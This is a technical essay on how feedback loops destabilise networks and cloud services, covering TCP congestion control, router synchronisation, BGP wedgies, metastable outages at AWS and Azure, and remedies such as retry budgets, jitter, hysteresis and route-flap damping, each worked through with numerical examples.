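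Jacobson and Karels made senders account for variation in delay and wait longer after each failed attempt. A new connection started with a window of one packet and added one for each acknowledgement, which doubled the window every round trip. Damage caused less than 1% of packet losses on most paths, so a sender could treat any loss as a sign of congestion and halve its window. As long as no packets were lost, it added one packet to the window per round trip.

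This rule is called additive increase and multiplicative decrease. Jacobson adopted it from earlier work by Raj Jain and his colleagues. *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) proves that it leads to equal shares. The senders in the paper's model receive only one bit of information, which indicates whether the network is overloaded. They don't know the network's capacity or the number of other senders.

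Suppose two senders share a line with a capacity of 100. In each round, each sender adds 5 to its rate if their total is at most 100, and otherwise both halve their rates.

| Moment | Sender 1 | Sender 2 | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 70 | 90 | 50 |
| First overload | 30 | 80 | 110 | 50 |
| After halving | 15 | 40 | 55 | 25 |
| Second overload | 40 | 65 | 105 | 25 |
| After halving | 20 | 32.5 | 52.5 | 12.5 |
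| Third overload | 45 | 57.5 | 102.5 | 12.5 |
| After halving | 22.5 | 28.75 | 51.25 | 6.25 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap unchanged, and halving both rates halves the gap, so the shares become more equal with every overload. If the senders also decreased by a fixed amount, the gap would stay at 50. If they used multiplication for both increases and decreases, sender 2's rate would always be three and a half times sender 1's. Chiu and Jain show that among linear rules using this one-bit signal, the decrease must be multiplicative and the increase must include a fixed amount.

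The total keeps rising past the capacity and falling back. This is unavoidable with a one-bit signal, because the senders can find the limit only by exceeding it. Larger steps reach the limit sooner but cause larger swings. On a real network, a queue in front of the line can keep it busy while the senders slow down.

The proof assumes that all senders receive the same signal at the same time and react together. Chiu and Jain left the effects of delay and unequal timing as open questions. Jacobson's own test shows why this assumption matters. Four computers at the laboratory sent files over one line to four at the university. With the old software, they retransmitted 4,000 of 11,000 packets and used only about 75% of the line's capacity for data. With the new software, they retransmitted 89 of 8,281 and used practically all of it. But the shares did not become equal, and two connections got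 8 kilobytes per second while two got 4.5. The difference arose because older software at two of the receivers delayed its acknowledgements. The computers sending to those receivers therefore transmitted in bursts and lost packets about three times as often, so they halved their windows more often.

The test compares the old and new software on the same line, so it is good evidence that the new rules prevent wasteful resending. Their contribution to the Internet's survival is harder to determine because, as Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* acknowledges, nobody can rerun its history without them. The repair was quick to deploy because it changed only the computers at each end. Jacobson thought this also limited it, because senders can avoid overloading a line, but only the routers where their traffic meets have enough information to ensure that each gets a fair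 share.

### Routers that fall into step

In 1988, the routers on one laboratory's local network each sent a status message every 120 seconds, using their own timers. Within hours of a restart, they were all sending at the same moment. Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, found that this can happen when a router resets its timer only after sending its own message and processing any that arrive in the meantime.

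Suppose a router takes 0.11 seconds to prepare or process a message, as in their simulations, and router B's timer runs out 0.05 seconds after router A's. Each router must prepare its own message and process the other's. Both finish 0.22 seconds after A's timer ran out, and both then restart their timers.

The pair then picks up other routers. If the timers run for 121 seconds, a single router sends a message every 121.11 seconds but the pair sends every 121.22, so the pair falls behind the single routers by 0.11 seconds per round. With 20 routers spread evenly over the two minutes, the next one is about 6 seconds away, and the pair reaches it after about 55 rounds, or just under two hours. A group of three falls behind twice as fast.

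Random variation in the timers can break up a group, because a router whose timer runs out early enough can finish and restart before the others interfere. But the variation has to be large compared with the processing time. Floyd and Jacobson calculated that routers at the Xerox PARC research centre, which took about 0.3 seconds to process a message, needed at least one second of random variation. They also found that adding a single router can turn an unsynchronised network into one where all the routers send together.

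Another remedy is to use a timer that keeps running while the router processes messages, so that routers no longer affect each other's timing. However, routers that start together after a power cut would then stay synchronized, since nothing would separate their timers.

The evidence that synchronisation caused harm is weaker than the evidence that it happened. In May 1992, Floyd and Jacobson sent runs of 1,000 test packets from Berkeley to MIT and Harvard, about one per second. Every run lost at least 3% of its packets, and in one run to MIT the losses recurred every 90 seconds. Routers in New England caused the losses because they could not forward packets while processing large status messages. Engineers solved the problem by changing the software so that the routers could do both at once. The fix confirms that processing blocked the traffic, but it is unclear whether the routers were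 also synchronised. Floyd and Jacobson had no direct evidence that synchronisation caused operational problems.

### Routes that never settle or settle wrongly

The Internet consists of many independently run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange routes. Each network advertises to its neighbours the destinations it can reach and the path to each, and uses its own policy to select among the routes it receives. Some combinations of policies have no stable outcome.

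Suppose networks A, B and C each have a direct link to network D. A prefers to reach D through B, B through C, and C through A. Each uses its direct link if its preferred route isn't available, and none accepts a longer route. At least one network must use its direct link, say A. Then C goes through A. B cannot go through C, because that route would be too long, so B uses its direct link. A's preferred route through B is now available, so A switches to it. The same argument applies if B or C uses its direct link, so the routes keep changing forever.

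Other combinations have several stable outcomes, including some that nobody wants. *BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2005) describes a case with four networks, numbered 1 to 4. Network 1 pays networks 2 and 4 to carry its traffic. Its main link is to network 4, and it has asked network 2 to use the link between them only as a backup. Network 2 is a customer of network 3. Networks 3 and 4 are peers, which exchange traffic as equals. Like most networks, network 3 prefers routes through its customers to routes through its peers.

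| Network | Intended path to network 1 | Path after the main link fails and returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 4, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The networks start in the intended state. When the main link fails, network 2 switches to the backup and announces this route to network 3, which passes it to network 4. When the main link returns, network 4 uses it again and announces the restored route to network 3. But network 3 prefers the route it now has through its customer, network 2, and keeps using it. Network 2 therefore never receives a route through network 3 and continues to use the backup. Networks 2 and 3 are both following their policies, so neither changes its route.

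Network 1 can restore the intended paths only by disconnecting the backup link while it is carrying traffic. Network 3 then has to use network 4 again, and announces that route to network 2. When network 1 reconnects the backup link, network 2 does not use it. If network 1 has two backup providers, it may have to disconnect both at once, because if it disconnects only the one carrying the unwanted traffic, the traffic moves to the other. Griffin and Huston point out that no single operator has the information to diagnose such a case, because the cause is partly the policies of distant networks.

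Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford published conditions in 2001 that rule out both problems:

- No network is its own provider through a chain of others. For example, A cannot be a customer of B, B of C, and C of A.
- A network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider.
- A network announces routes through its customers to everyone, but announces routes through peers and providers only to its customers.

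Under these conditions, BGP reaches a single stable outcome once links stop failing, whatever the order in which messages arrive. For each destination, routes through customers settle first, from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards, because a network's customer routes depend only on its customers' choices and customer relationships form no circles. The remaining networks have to use peers or providers. A peer announces only routes through its own customers, which have already settled, so the remaining networks' choices can settle from the top downwards.

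The endless example breaks these conditions. If D is a customer of A, B and C, then A may prefer the route through B only if B is also A's customer. By the same rule, C must be B's customer and A must be C's, which makes a circle of customers and providers. In the four-network case, network 2 breaks the second condition because it prefers a route through its provider, network 3, to the direct route to its customer, network 1.

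Networks don't need a central authority to follow the second and third conditions, because each can do so by looking only at its own contracts. The first condition covers the whole Internet, but a circle of companies in which each pays the next would be an odd business arrangement. However, the conditions limit networks' choices. If network 2 followed them, it would use the backup link all the time, which network 1 wanted to avoid.

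### Failures that nobody explained

These accounts identify the mechanisms of failure unusually well, but they are a poor guide to how often failures like these happen. Rosen reported that the 1980 collapse was the first problem of its kind in a year and a half, and one event is not enough to estimate a rate. *BGP Wedgies* explains how networks can get stuck but does not count how many have done so.

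The record also contains only cases that someone managed to diagnose. Floyd and Jacobson found one path that lost packets every 318 seconds, another that lost them every 15 seconds, and others with long delays every 45 seconds, but could not explain any of these problems. They noticed the problems because they recurred regularly. Irregular faults would have been harder to distinguish from ordinary congestion.

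Diagnosis was also easier when one group controlled the whole system. Rosen's colleagues could copy the memory of several routers and see the same three numbers in each. In a BGP wedgie, the evidence is divided among companies that may not share it. Traffic also still arrives, but by a slower or more expensive path, so such failures could last a long time without anyone recording them.

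## Records of failure in cloud services

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing from data centres with many thousands of machines. After a serious outage, they often publish a post-mortem, a report on what went wrong and how engineers repaired it. One company usually runs the whole service, so its engineers, unlike the operators in a BGP wedgie, can see all the evidence, but outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes.

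### A search through public reports

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of incident reports for metastable failures. The reports came from the status pages of large cloud providers, collections of post-mortems and weekly outage digests. Because the reports had no common format, the researchers looked for typical signs: a temporary trigger, extra work it caused, and repairs such as load shedding (deliberately rejecting some requests). They found 21 cases, and marked some as only plausible because the reports lacked detail. They added one from Twitter, where two of the researchers worked, for a total of 22 cases at 11 organisations.

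Engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations or code, accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and about 35% of the incidents involved a load spike. Nearly half of the incidents had more than one trigger. Client retries sustained more than half of the failures. The 18 outages with a known duration lasted from ten minutes to just over three days, with a median of about five and a half hours.

Operators shed load in more than 55% of the cases. This figure partly reflects the search method, because load shedding was one of the signs that Huang and colleagues looked for. The ten-minute case doesn't fit their definition because the database cluster was stable. It was using only 10% to 30% of its capacity and recovered by itself once the trigger had gone.

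At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the decade before the study were metastable failures (April 2011, June 2014, September 2015 and December 2021). Such failures are therefore fairly common among the worst outages, but the sample is so small that four out of 15 is statistically consistent with any long-run share between 8% and 55%.

Huang and colleagues also used the cases to broaden the earlier model of metastable failures, which concentrated on rising load. A trigger, such as a crash or inefficient new code, can instead reduce capacity, and so can the feedback loop that follows. Suppose a database can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores copies of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so together they can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests go to the database. Most time out before the database answers,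 so the application has nothing to put back in the cache, and the database stays overloaded.

In the broader model, a system is stable if its normal load is below C/(w_L × w_C). Here C is the normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which the feedback loop can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. For the server in the opening example, which can handle 1,000 requests a second, the limit is again 500. If overload could also halve the server's capacity, the limit would be 250.

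Above this limit, a system may still recover if the trigger is short. Suppose the server has a load of 800 and a capacity of 1,000, and each second of overload adds extra work equal to 5% of the load. The server will recover if the trigger lasts less than five seconds. With a load of 600, it could withstand about 13 seconds.

### Reproducing the failures

The Twitter case began during a test at peak load. A long queue of requests filled the memory of a core service, so the service spent more time on garbage collection, which frees memory that a program no longer needs. This slowed request handling and made the queue longer. Operators began shedding load 35 minutes after the peak. Later, the load was more than 20% lower than shortly before the peak, but the queue was more than 50% longer and the success rate was still falling. The service recovered only after the operators restarted it.

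Twitter's records show that long queues and garbage collection occur together, which does not prove that either causes the other. Huang and colleagues therefore wrote a small program that allocated memory for each request. They raised the number of requests, then lowered it. The queue stayed long and the time spent on garbage collection stayed high after the load had fallen. Giving the program more memory let it withstand longer triggers but did not eliminate the risk of this failure.

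Another experiment used the MongoDB database on three servers. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and resent a failed request up to four times. The trigger was a temporary cut in the main server's processing power.

| Processing power removed | Length of the cut | Normal load (requests per second) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
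| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the failed run, clients sent about 20,000 requests a second after the server had regained its full power, and only about 600 of these succeeded. The system was still in this state when the run ended after 500 seconds. The results confirm that resending requests can alone sustain an overload. The exact boundary is less certain because the paper presents only one run for each condition, and chance could have decided such close cases.

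A third experiment reproduced the cache failure. At low loads, the system recovered even after losing its entire cache, while at higher loads a smaller loss was enough to cause a lasting failure. Increasing the request timeout from one second to two made the system less vulnerable, because more of the database's answers arrived in time to refill the cache. But with a longer timeout, clients take longer to notice a request that has really failed. Huang and colleagues counted a failure as lasting if it continued for an hour, although they expected most caches to refill eventually.

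### Repairs that increased the risk

Engineers who overlook a feedback loop may strengthen it when they try to prevent the next outage. In the 2014 AWS failure, storage servers had to contact a locking service regularly to remain in use. When the locking service became overloaded, the servers retried several times and then withdrew from service. Engineers concluded that the servers had stopped retrying too soon and decided they should keep retrying. Huang and colleagues point out that unlimited retries can make such an overload worse. About a year later, a different AWS database failed when its storage servers kept requesting membership data without slowing down. The similarity does not show that the earlier decision caused the later failure.

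After a retry storm at Spotify in April 2013, engineers added detailed logging of failed requests to find the cause. In June, a load spike made requests fail again, and the logging added work to each retry, which increased the overload.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage disrupted AWS services in Northern Virginia for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an ordering error that helped cause a lock-in, which then helped cause an oscillation.

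| Time (Pacific) | Event | Form of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | The database service DynamoDB loses its network addresses | Ordering error |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers restore the addresses, but the system that manages physical servers cannot recover | Lock-in |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting parts of that system | |
| 5:28 AM | All physical servers are back under management | Lock-in ends |
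| 5:30 AM | Some load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, start to have connection errors | Oscillation |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off automatic failover, and the errors stop | |
| 2:09 PM | Engineers switch automatic failover back on | |
| 2:20 PM | AWS declares the outage over | |

DynamoDB uses the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses, to direct clients to its load balancers. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan of which load balancers to use. Three independent programs called DNS Enactors put the plans into effect. An Enactor checks only once, before it starts applying a plan, that the plan is newer than the one in use.

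AWS describes the following sequence, illustrated here with invented plan numbers. Enactor 1 checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 and is then delayed for a long time. Meanwhile, the Planner writes many more plans, and Enactor 2 applies plan 140 everywhere. When Enactor 1 reaches DynamoDB's main address, its outdated check doesn't stop it from replacing plan 140 with plan 100. Enactor 2 then runs a clean-up that deletes very old plans, including plan 100, which is now back in use. In the actual incident, deleting the plan removed every address for the regional service and left the system in an inconsistent state that no Enactor could repair.

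Each Enactor made its changes in transactions, so two Enactors could not mix parts of their plans at one address. This kept each update consistent but did not keep the updates in order. A check at write time, like the one a storage server makes with fencing tokens, would have rejected plan 100. A separate weakness was that the clean-up deleted plans by age, even if they were in use.

The lock-in affected EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. Its management system holds a lease on each physical server and must check the server every few minutes to keep the lease. These checks needed DynamoDB, so leases began to expire during the DNS failure. Virtual servers already running kept working, but EC2 could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

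When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 AM, the management system tried to renew a very large number of server leases. It worked through them so slowly that many attempts timed out, and it then queued new attempts to replace them. Suppose such a system can process 1,000 attempts a minute, each attempt expires after five minutes, and 20,000 servers need leases. The system completes 5,000 attempts before the other 15,000 expire. If it processes the queue in order, it spends the next 15 minutes on expired attempts, and by then the replacements have expired too.

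This was a metastable failure, and engineers had no established procedure for it. They ended it by limiting new work and restarting some of the management system's machines, which cleared their queues. In the example, if engineers empty the queue and admit 4,000 servers at a time, the system can finish each batch in four minutes, before any attempt expires.

The recovery then caused health checks to oscillate. EC2 was starting virtual servers again, but another system had a backlog of network configurations to send them, and load balancers began using new virtual servers before their configurations had arrived. Health checks on some working equipment therefore failed and then passed on the next attempt, so the equipment was removed from DNS after each failure and restored when the next check passed.

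These changes added load to the health-check system, which slowed down and triggered automatic failover. Failover is supposed to move traffic away from a failed group of data centres, but here it removed working capacity. The connection errors stopped after engineers disabled automatic failover at 9:36 AM, an hour before the network configurations were back on schedule. Failover was therefore causing most of the remaining harm to the load balancers. It is unclear whether the health checks would have kept alternating after the configurations caught up.

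Other recovery mechanisms also stalled. Redshift, a data analysis service, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. It began replacing machines but could not get new ones from EC2, which left some customers' systems unavailable. AWS finished repairing those systems at 4:05 AM on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the outage officially ended.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the ordering error and add protection against incorrect plans. It announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during failover, which reduces the gain of the failover response. For EC2, it announced tests of how the management system recovers. It also announced a limit, based on queue length, on incoming work for the EC2 systems that distribute data such as network configurations.

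These measures match the mechanisms in the summary, but outsiders cannot check AWS's account against its internal records. AWS also never explained what slowed down the first Enactor, according to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer.

### Workers that woke too late

The oscillation at the gaming company mentioned earlier occurred without a long queue or lost messages. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* reconstructs it from an internal post-mortem. A manager program was meant to keep a minimum number of servers, called workers, active. Active workers sent the manager regular signals called heartbeats. If a worker's heartbeats stopped, the manager sent it a command to sleep and sent an idle worker a command to wake up.

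Workers could be so busy handling requests that they missed heartbeats, and the manager could not tell them apart from crashed workers. Waking a worker also took longer than putting one to sleep, because it could require setting up a new virtual machine. Suppose ten active workers can handle the load, waking a worker takes 30 seconds, putting one to sleep is immediate, and the manager acts ten seconds after a worker's last heartbeat.

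| Seconds | Event | Active workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Three of the ten workers crash, and the other seven become overloaded | 7 |
| 10 | The manager begins waking three replacements; the seven send their last heartbeats | 7 |
| 20 | The manager puts the seven to sleep and begins waking seven others | 0 |
| 40 | The first three replacements become active and are overloaded at once | 3 |
| 50 | The manager puts those three to sleep; the next seven become active | 7 |
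| 60 | The manager puts those seven to sleep | 0 |
| 80 | Another three become active | 3 |

The pattern repeats every 40 seconds. Ten workers would be enough, but they are never all active at the same time. In the actual incident, the number of active workers also kept rising and falling, even after the crashed workers had recovered.

The paper's redesigned manager delays the sleep commands. When a worker's heartbeats stop, the manager looks for an idle replacement. If it finds one, it starts waking the replacement and marks the original worker as "snoozing", but leaves the original running for a set time. If there is no idle worker, the manager marks the silent worker as "pending timeout" and tries again later. A "waking up" state prevents the manager from choosing the same replacement twice.

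The timing must satisfy this condition:

wake-up delay + heartbeat timeout < sleep delay

In the example, the sleep delay must be longer than 40 seconds. A 31-second delay would ensure that each worker's own replacement is active before the worker sleeps. However, overloaded workers can time out up to ten seconds apart, so their replacements can also arrive up to ten seconds apart. A sleep command during that gap could remove a worker while the group is still too small.

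With a sleep delay of 45 seconds, the original seven workers are still running when the first three replacements become active at 40 seconds. That makes ten, so the overload ends. Seven more become active at 50 seconds, and at 65 seconds the manager can put the original seven to sleep and still have ten. The drawback is that 17 workers run for 15 seconds.

The proof that the new manager always recovers has three parts:

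- There are always enough replacements on the way. The manager never marks a worker as snoozing without waking another, so if only seven of the ten required workers are running, at least three are waking up.
- All these replacements become active before any sleep command takes effect, because of the timing condition. The number of running workers therefore reaches ten.
- Once ten are running, none is overloaded. Their heartbeats return, and the manager has no reason to send more sleep commands.

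The proof starts from any state that a temporary series of crashes could leave behind. Writing it required recognising only that sleep commands could make the situation worse and wake-up commands could make it better. It did not require knowing that overload suppressed heartbeats.

Several assumptions simplify the proof but make the result harder to apply. One is that overload ends as soon as enough workers are running, whereas a real worker might have a backlog and keep missing heartbeats. Others are that the number of workers needed to avoid overload equals the minimum the manager maintains, that sleep commands take effect immediately, and that crashes eventually stop.

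The proof also assumes every wake-up succeeds, although the protocol includes a rule for workers that fail to wake in time. Designers have to estimate the wake-up delay from measurements, and an estimate from an ordinary day could be far too low during an outage. In October 2025, for example, new virtual servers at AWS were unavailable or lacked network connections for hours.

The researchers reproduced the original failure in a simulation of 40 workers, using 1,000 runs of 100 simulated seconds each. The simulated cluster recovered from some states but kept oscillating in others, which supports their explanation of the incident. The case for the redesign depends on the proof, and the paper reports no trial on the gaming platform.

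### Post-mortems from 2026

Health checks also prolonged an outage of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes the incident, which affected the Sweden Central region on 29 September. At 09:38 UTC, a busy time of day, Microsoft began updating an internal service, and the update cleared the service's caches. Two software defects also made most requests bypass the caches. By about 10:00, a second service, which supplied account information, was receiving about 20 times its normal traffic.

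The surge used up the available network connections, so running copies, or instances, of the second service could not reach their database. An automatic health check required a database connection and restarted any instance without one. Fewer instances remained to handle the traffic, and clients retried their failed requests. Engineers confirmed by 13:55 that the database was healthy. Adding computing power did not help.

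At 15:40, engineers changed the health check so that it no longer depended on the database. The restarts stopped, and the service recovered within 18 minutes. Engineers did not identify the source of the extra traffic until 16:30, after the service had recovered. The recovery is therefore good evidence that the restart loop was prolonging the failure. However, Microsoft does not report when the surge ended, so it is unclear how long the loop could have continued without the extra traffic.

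The next day, an Azure networking failure began when many network gateways updated and restarted at about the same time. Microsoft normally updates the gateways gradually, but it had paused some of the updates, and the pause expired on 30 September. The restarted gateways all requested their configurations from shared control services. An earlier software change had made each request slower to process, and the services became overloaded.

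Some gateways work in pairs so that one can carry traffic while the other updates. A restarted gateway was marked healthy before it had its configuration, so the update moved on to its partner too early and both lost their connections. After about 30 minutes without a new configuration, they reverted to the last one known to work. Unlike the old plan at AWS, the old configuration was safe to use because having a working route mattered more than having the latest one.

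Engineers paused the updates at 21:45 UTC, but the control services did not recover fully until engineers finished reversing the earlier software change at 02:15. A retry loop might have contributed, but the slower processing is enough to explain why pausing the updates did not work. Because that cause was still present, the incident does not clearly count as a metastable failure.

Some other post-mortems from 2026 describe simpler errors or give too little detail to classify. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects Internet traffic, attributed its route leak of 22 January to an error in an automated routing policy. On 29 May, Azure OpenAI had errors in several regions for more than seven hours. In an early notice, Microsoft attributed them to high memory use in a load-balancing service. That memory use could have either started a feedback loop or resulted from one.

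### Failures outside the record

Published post-mortems do not show how often a vulnerable system fails. Isaacs and colleagues call metastable failures rare but potentially catastrophic, though calculating a rate would also require counting the triggers that systems survived. Twenty failures could follow 25 triggers or 25,000, and the published reports would look the same. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. Huang and colleagues found four cases each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, but those totals depend on how much each company publishes.

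Near misses seldom appear in these records. The Twitter failure set off internal alarms but never caused an outage, and it became public because people with access to the company's data wrote about it. Near misses would be especially useful for learning which safeguards work, since major outages mostly involve safeguards that failed.

Companies also set their own thresholds for publication. AWS promises a public summary when an incident has a broad and significant effect on customers, such as when a large share of requests to manage a service fail, so smaller failures can go unreported. In a post on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, Singh (2026) described moving a system away from Azure in the middle of the night because of errors that began on 28 April, and asked why the public incident history did not mention them. The post illustrates how a failure can matter to a customer without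 entering the public record, although a single customer's report does not establish the cause or extent of the problem.

The missing rates are hard to estimate by testing, because tests catch few of these failures. In the MongoDB experiment, a ten-second trigger caused a lasting failure, but a test with a nine-second trigger would have revealed no problem.

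## Design techniques that keep coordination stable

Designers can make the parts of a system respond less strongly to errors, keep them from acting alike, make them switch less often, or make some decisions in advance. They can also check a design with models and proofs before using it. All of these methods have drawbacks, and some have slowed recovery.

### Limiting the response to failure

Retries multiply when services call one another in layers. Suppose a web page calls an account service, which calls a storage service, which calls a database, and each caller makes up to three attempts. If the database is down, the storage service calls it three times and reports a failure. The account service then tries the storage service twice more, and the page does the same with the account service. One visit to the page can therefore cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database calls.

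A retry budget limits retries to a fixed share of a caller's traffic. With a budget of 10%, a caller that receives 1,000 requests makes at most 1,100 calls.

| Retry rule | Most database calls per 1,000 page visits |
|---|---|
| No retries | 1,000 |
| Three attempts in all three layers | 27,000 |
| Three attempts in one layer only | 3,000 |
| 10% budget in all three layers | 1,331 |
| 10% budget in one layer only | 1,100 |

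With a 10% budget, the server in the opening example would become vulnerable only above 909 requests a second instead of 500, so its normal load of 800 would be safe.

A retry budget lets some requests fail when a retry would have saved them. If one call in five fails at random, three attempts raise the success rate from 80% to 99.2%, but a 10% budget covers only half the failures and raises it to 88%. If one call in twenty fails, the budget covers every retry. Budgets also work badly for clients that send very few requests, because 10% of one request is less than one retry. If engineers allow every client at least one retry, a million such clients can still cause a retry storm together.

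Exponential backoff doubles the wait before each retry, for example from one second to two, four and eight. It works well when the number of clients is fixed and each finishes one request before starting another. A thousand such clients send about 1,000 requests a second if they wait one second between attempts, and 125 if they wait eight. Backoff helps less when new requests keep arriving. If 800 new requests arrive each second and clients resend each one once, the server eventually receives 1,600 a second whether the wait is one second or eight. The longer wait only postpones the extra load, which helps if the fault ends before the retries arrive. Backoff can also slow recovery, since clients still in a long wait stay idle after the service returns.

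Load shedding limits the work at the server instead. Isaacs and colleagues simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Clients waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. The load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned to 5. The server recovered when its queue had room for only 35 requests, but with room for 150 it did not recover in the remaining 30 minutes. The larger queue probably prevented recovery because it takes 15 seconds to clear when full, so the server spends its time on requests that clients have already given up on. The smaller queue clears in 3.5 seconds, so most answers probably arrive in time.

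Rejecting requests takes work too. If a rejection takes a tenth as much work as an answer, a server that can answer 1,000 requests a second will spend all its capacity on rejections when 10,000 arrive each second. Rejecting individual calls at random makes tasks that need many calls likely to fail. If a page needs ten calls and the server rejects 10% of calls, only about 35% of pages load completely. Rejecting some page requests outright, before making any of their calls, wastes less work.

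### Breaking symmetry

Backoff alone does not separate clients that failed at the same moment. If 1,000 clients fail together and each waits exactly ten seconds, they all return together. Jitter makes each client wait a random time instead. If that time is between 0 and 20 seconds, the average wait is still ten seconds, but only about 50 clients return each second. Some clients wait up to twice as long, however. More clients need a wider range, because 100,000 clients spread over the same 20 seconds would return at 5,000 a second. The range must also be long compared with how long components delay one another, as the case of the synchronized routers shows.

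Random choice can limit how many agents respond to the same report. Suppose each agent picks two of 100 servers at random and uses the less loaded one. Each server is in 2% of the possible pairs, so it attracts at most about 2% of the agents at a time, even if an old report wrongly shows it as empty. This doesn't help when there are only two servers, because every agent compares the same pair.

Agents sometimes need to make the same random choice. *Designing a Family of Coordination Algorithms* (Decker and Lesser, 1995) describes a way to do this when two agents announce at the same time that they will do the same job. Each agent's way of doing the job has its own random number, and all agents follow the rule that the smallest number wins, so the loser can withdraw without sending another message. The agents must wait long enough for each other's announcements to arrive before they start,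 and if an announcement gets lost, both may do the job.

The usual way to prevent deadlock is to number the resources and require every agent to take them in ascending order. Each agent then waits only for a resource numbered higher than any it holds. Agents can't end up waiting for each other in a circle, because the numbers would have to keep rising all the way around. In the earlier deadlock over the last slots on servers A and B, both agents would have to take a slot on A before asking for one on B, so the second agent would wait for A without holding the slot on B that the first agent needs.

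An agent has to know in advance which resources it will need to follow this rule. If it holds resource 5 and discovers that it needs resource 3, it must release 5 and start again. Agents may also hold some resources earlier than they need them, which keeps others waiting. The guarantee covers only numbered resources, so agents can still deadlock over something the designers forgot to number, such as space in a shared memory buffer.

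### Switching less often

Hysteresis uses different thresholds for entering and leaving a state. For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. A minimum dwell time makes a system stay in each state for at least a set period.

Frequent switching can do harm even if every option is good. Suppose servers A and B can run in two modes. In each minute of mode 1, A finishes its own backlog and takes over B's, which doubles because A has to rebuild the data. Mode 2 is the same with the roles reversed. Either mode clears the backlog within two minutes if the system stays in it. For example, if B starts with 10 jobs, mode 1 turns them into 20 jobs on A in the first minute and clears them in the second. But if the system changes mode every minute, the 20 jobs on A become 40 on B, then 80 on A, and so on.

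In *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), Hespanha and Morse proved that switching among linear systems that are each stable on their own preserves stability if the switches are slow enough on average. The proof uses a measure of the error that shrinks between switches and grows by at most a fixed factor at each switch. If the measure halves every minute and a switch can at most quadruple it, the error is certain to fade if the average time between switches is more than two minutes. With three minutes between switches, each cycle multiplies the measure by at most 4 × 1/8, or one half.

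The guarantee holds despite short bursts of switching if the number of switches in any period of length T is at most N₀ + T/τ, where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ is a fixed allowance. With an average dwell time of ten minutes and an allowance of three, a system can switch up to nine times in an hour, including three times in immediate succession.

This flexibility matters because a fixed minimum dwell time can hold a system in a bad state. Hespanha and Morse point out that in a nonlinear system, the error may grow without limit before the minimum time is up. They therefore analyse a form of hysteresis in which a supervisor records the prediction errors of the model behind each controller, gradually discounting old errors. The supervisor replaces the current controller only if its model's recorded error is at least 1 + h times that of another controller's model. They prove that this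 keeps switching slow on average, even when noise prevents it from ever stopping. The guaranteed average interval between switches is ln(1 + h)/(2λm), where m is the number of controllers and 2λ is the rate at which the record fades. With two controllers and a record that fades by 1% a second, a margin h of 20% guarantees an average of about nine seconds, and a margin of 100% about 35. A wider margin also lets a worse controller stay in use for longer.

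These results assume current information and a single supervisor. Vu and Morgansen's *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* gives a stability condition for linear systems with delays that sets upper limits on the delays and a lower limit on the average dwell time.

Coordination is harder to stabilize when many agents share the same threshold. Suppose the 100 agents in the opening example move only if the other server has at least 30 fewer agents. A 60/40 split is stable, though uneven. But at 70/30, all 70 agents on the busier server move at once, and all 100 start swinging between the servers. Requiring each agent to stay for ten minutes would only slow the swing. To prevent it, the agents need either different thresholds or a lower gain, such as a small probability of moving.

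### Route-flap damping

In the 1990s, many Internet routers had too little processing power to keep up with routes that repeatedly disappeared and returned, or "flapped". *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) described a remedy meant to reduce this work and prevent sustained oscillation without delaying routes that were generally stable.

A router with damping keeps a penalty for each route it receives from each neighbour. Under one manufacturer's default settings in 2002, each withdrawal of the route added 1,000 to the penalty and each change of path added 500. The penalty halved every 15 minutes. Once it passed 2,000, the router ignored the route until the penalty fell below 750. Three withdrawals two minutes apart raised the penalty to about 2,740, so the router ignored the route for 28 minutes.

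Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002) found in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* that a single withdrawal could have much the same effect. In their example, routers 1 to 5 all connect to one another, router 1 has the only link to a destination, and router X connects only to router 5. When router 1 withdraws its route, router 5 still has routes through the other routers. It tries several of them before it finds that they all depend on the lost link, and it reports each change to X.

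| Message from router 5 to X | Penalty added | Total, ignoring decay |
|---|---|---|
| New path through 2 and 1 | 500 | 500 |
| New path through 2, 3 and 1 | 500 | 1,000 |
| New path through 3, 4, 2 and 1 | 500 | 1,500 |
| No route | 1,000 | 2,500 |

X now ignores the route until the penalty falls to 750, which takes about 26 minutes. During that time, X cannot reach the destination even if router 1 restores its link. This happens because the penalty rule counted the network's search for another path as instability.

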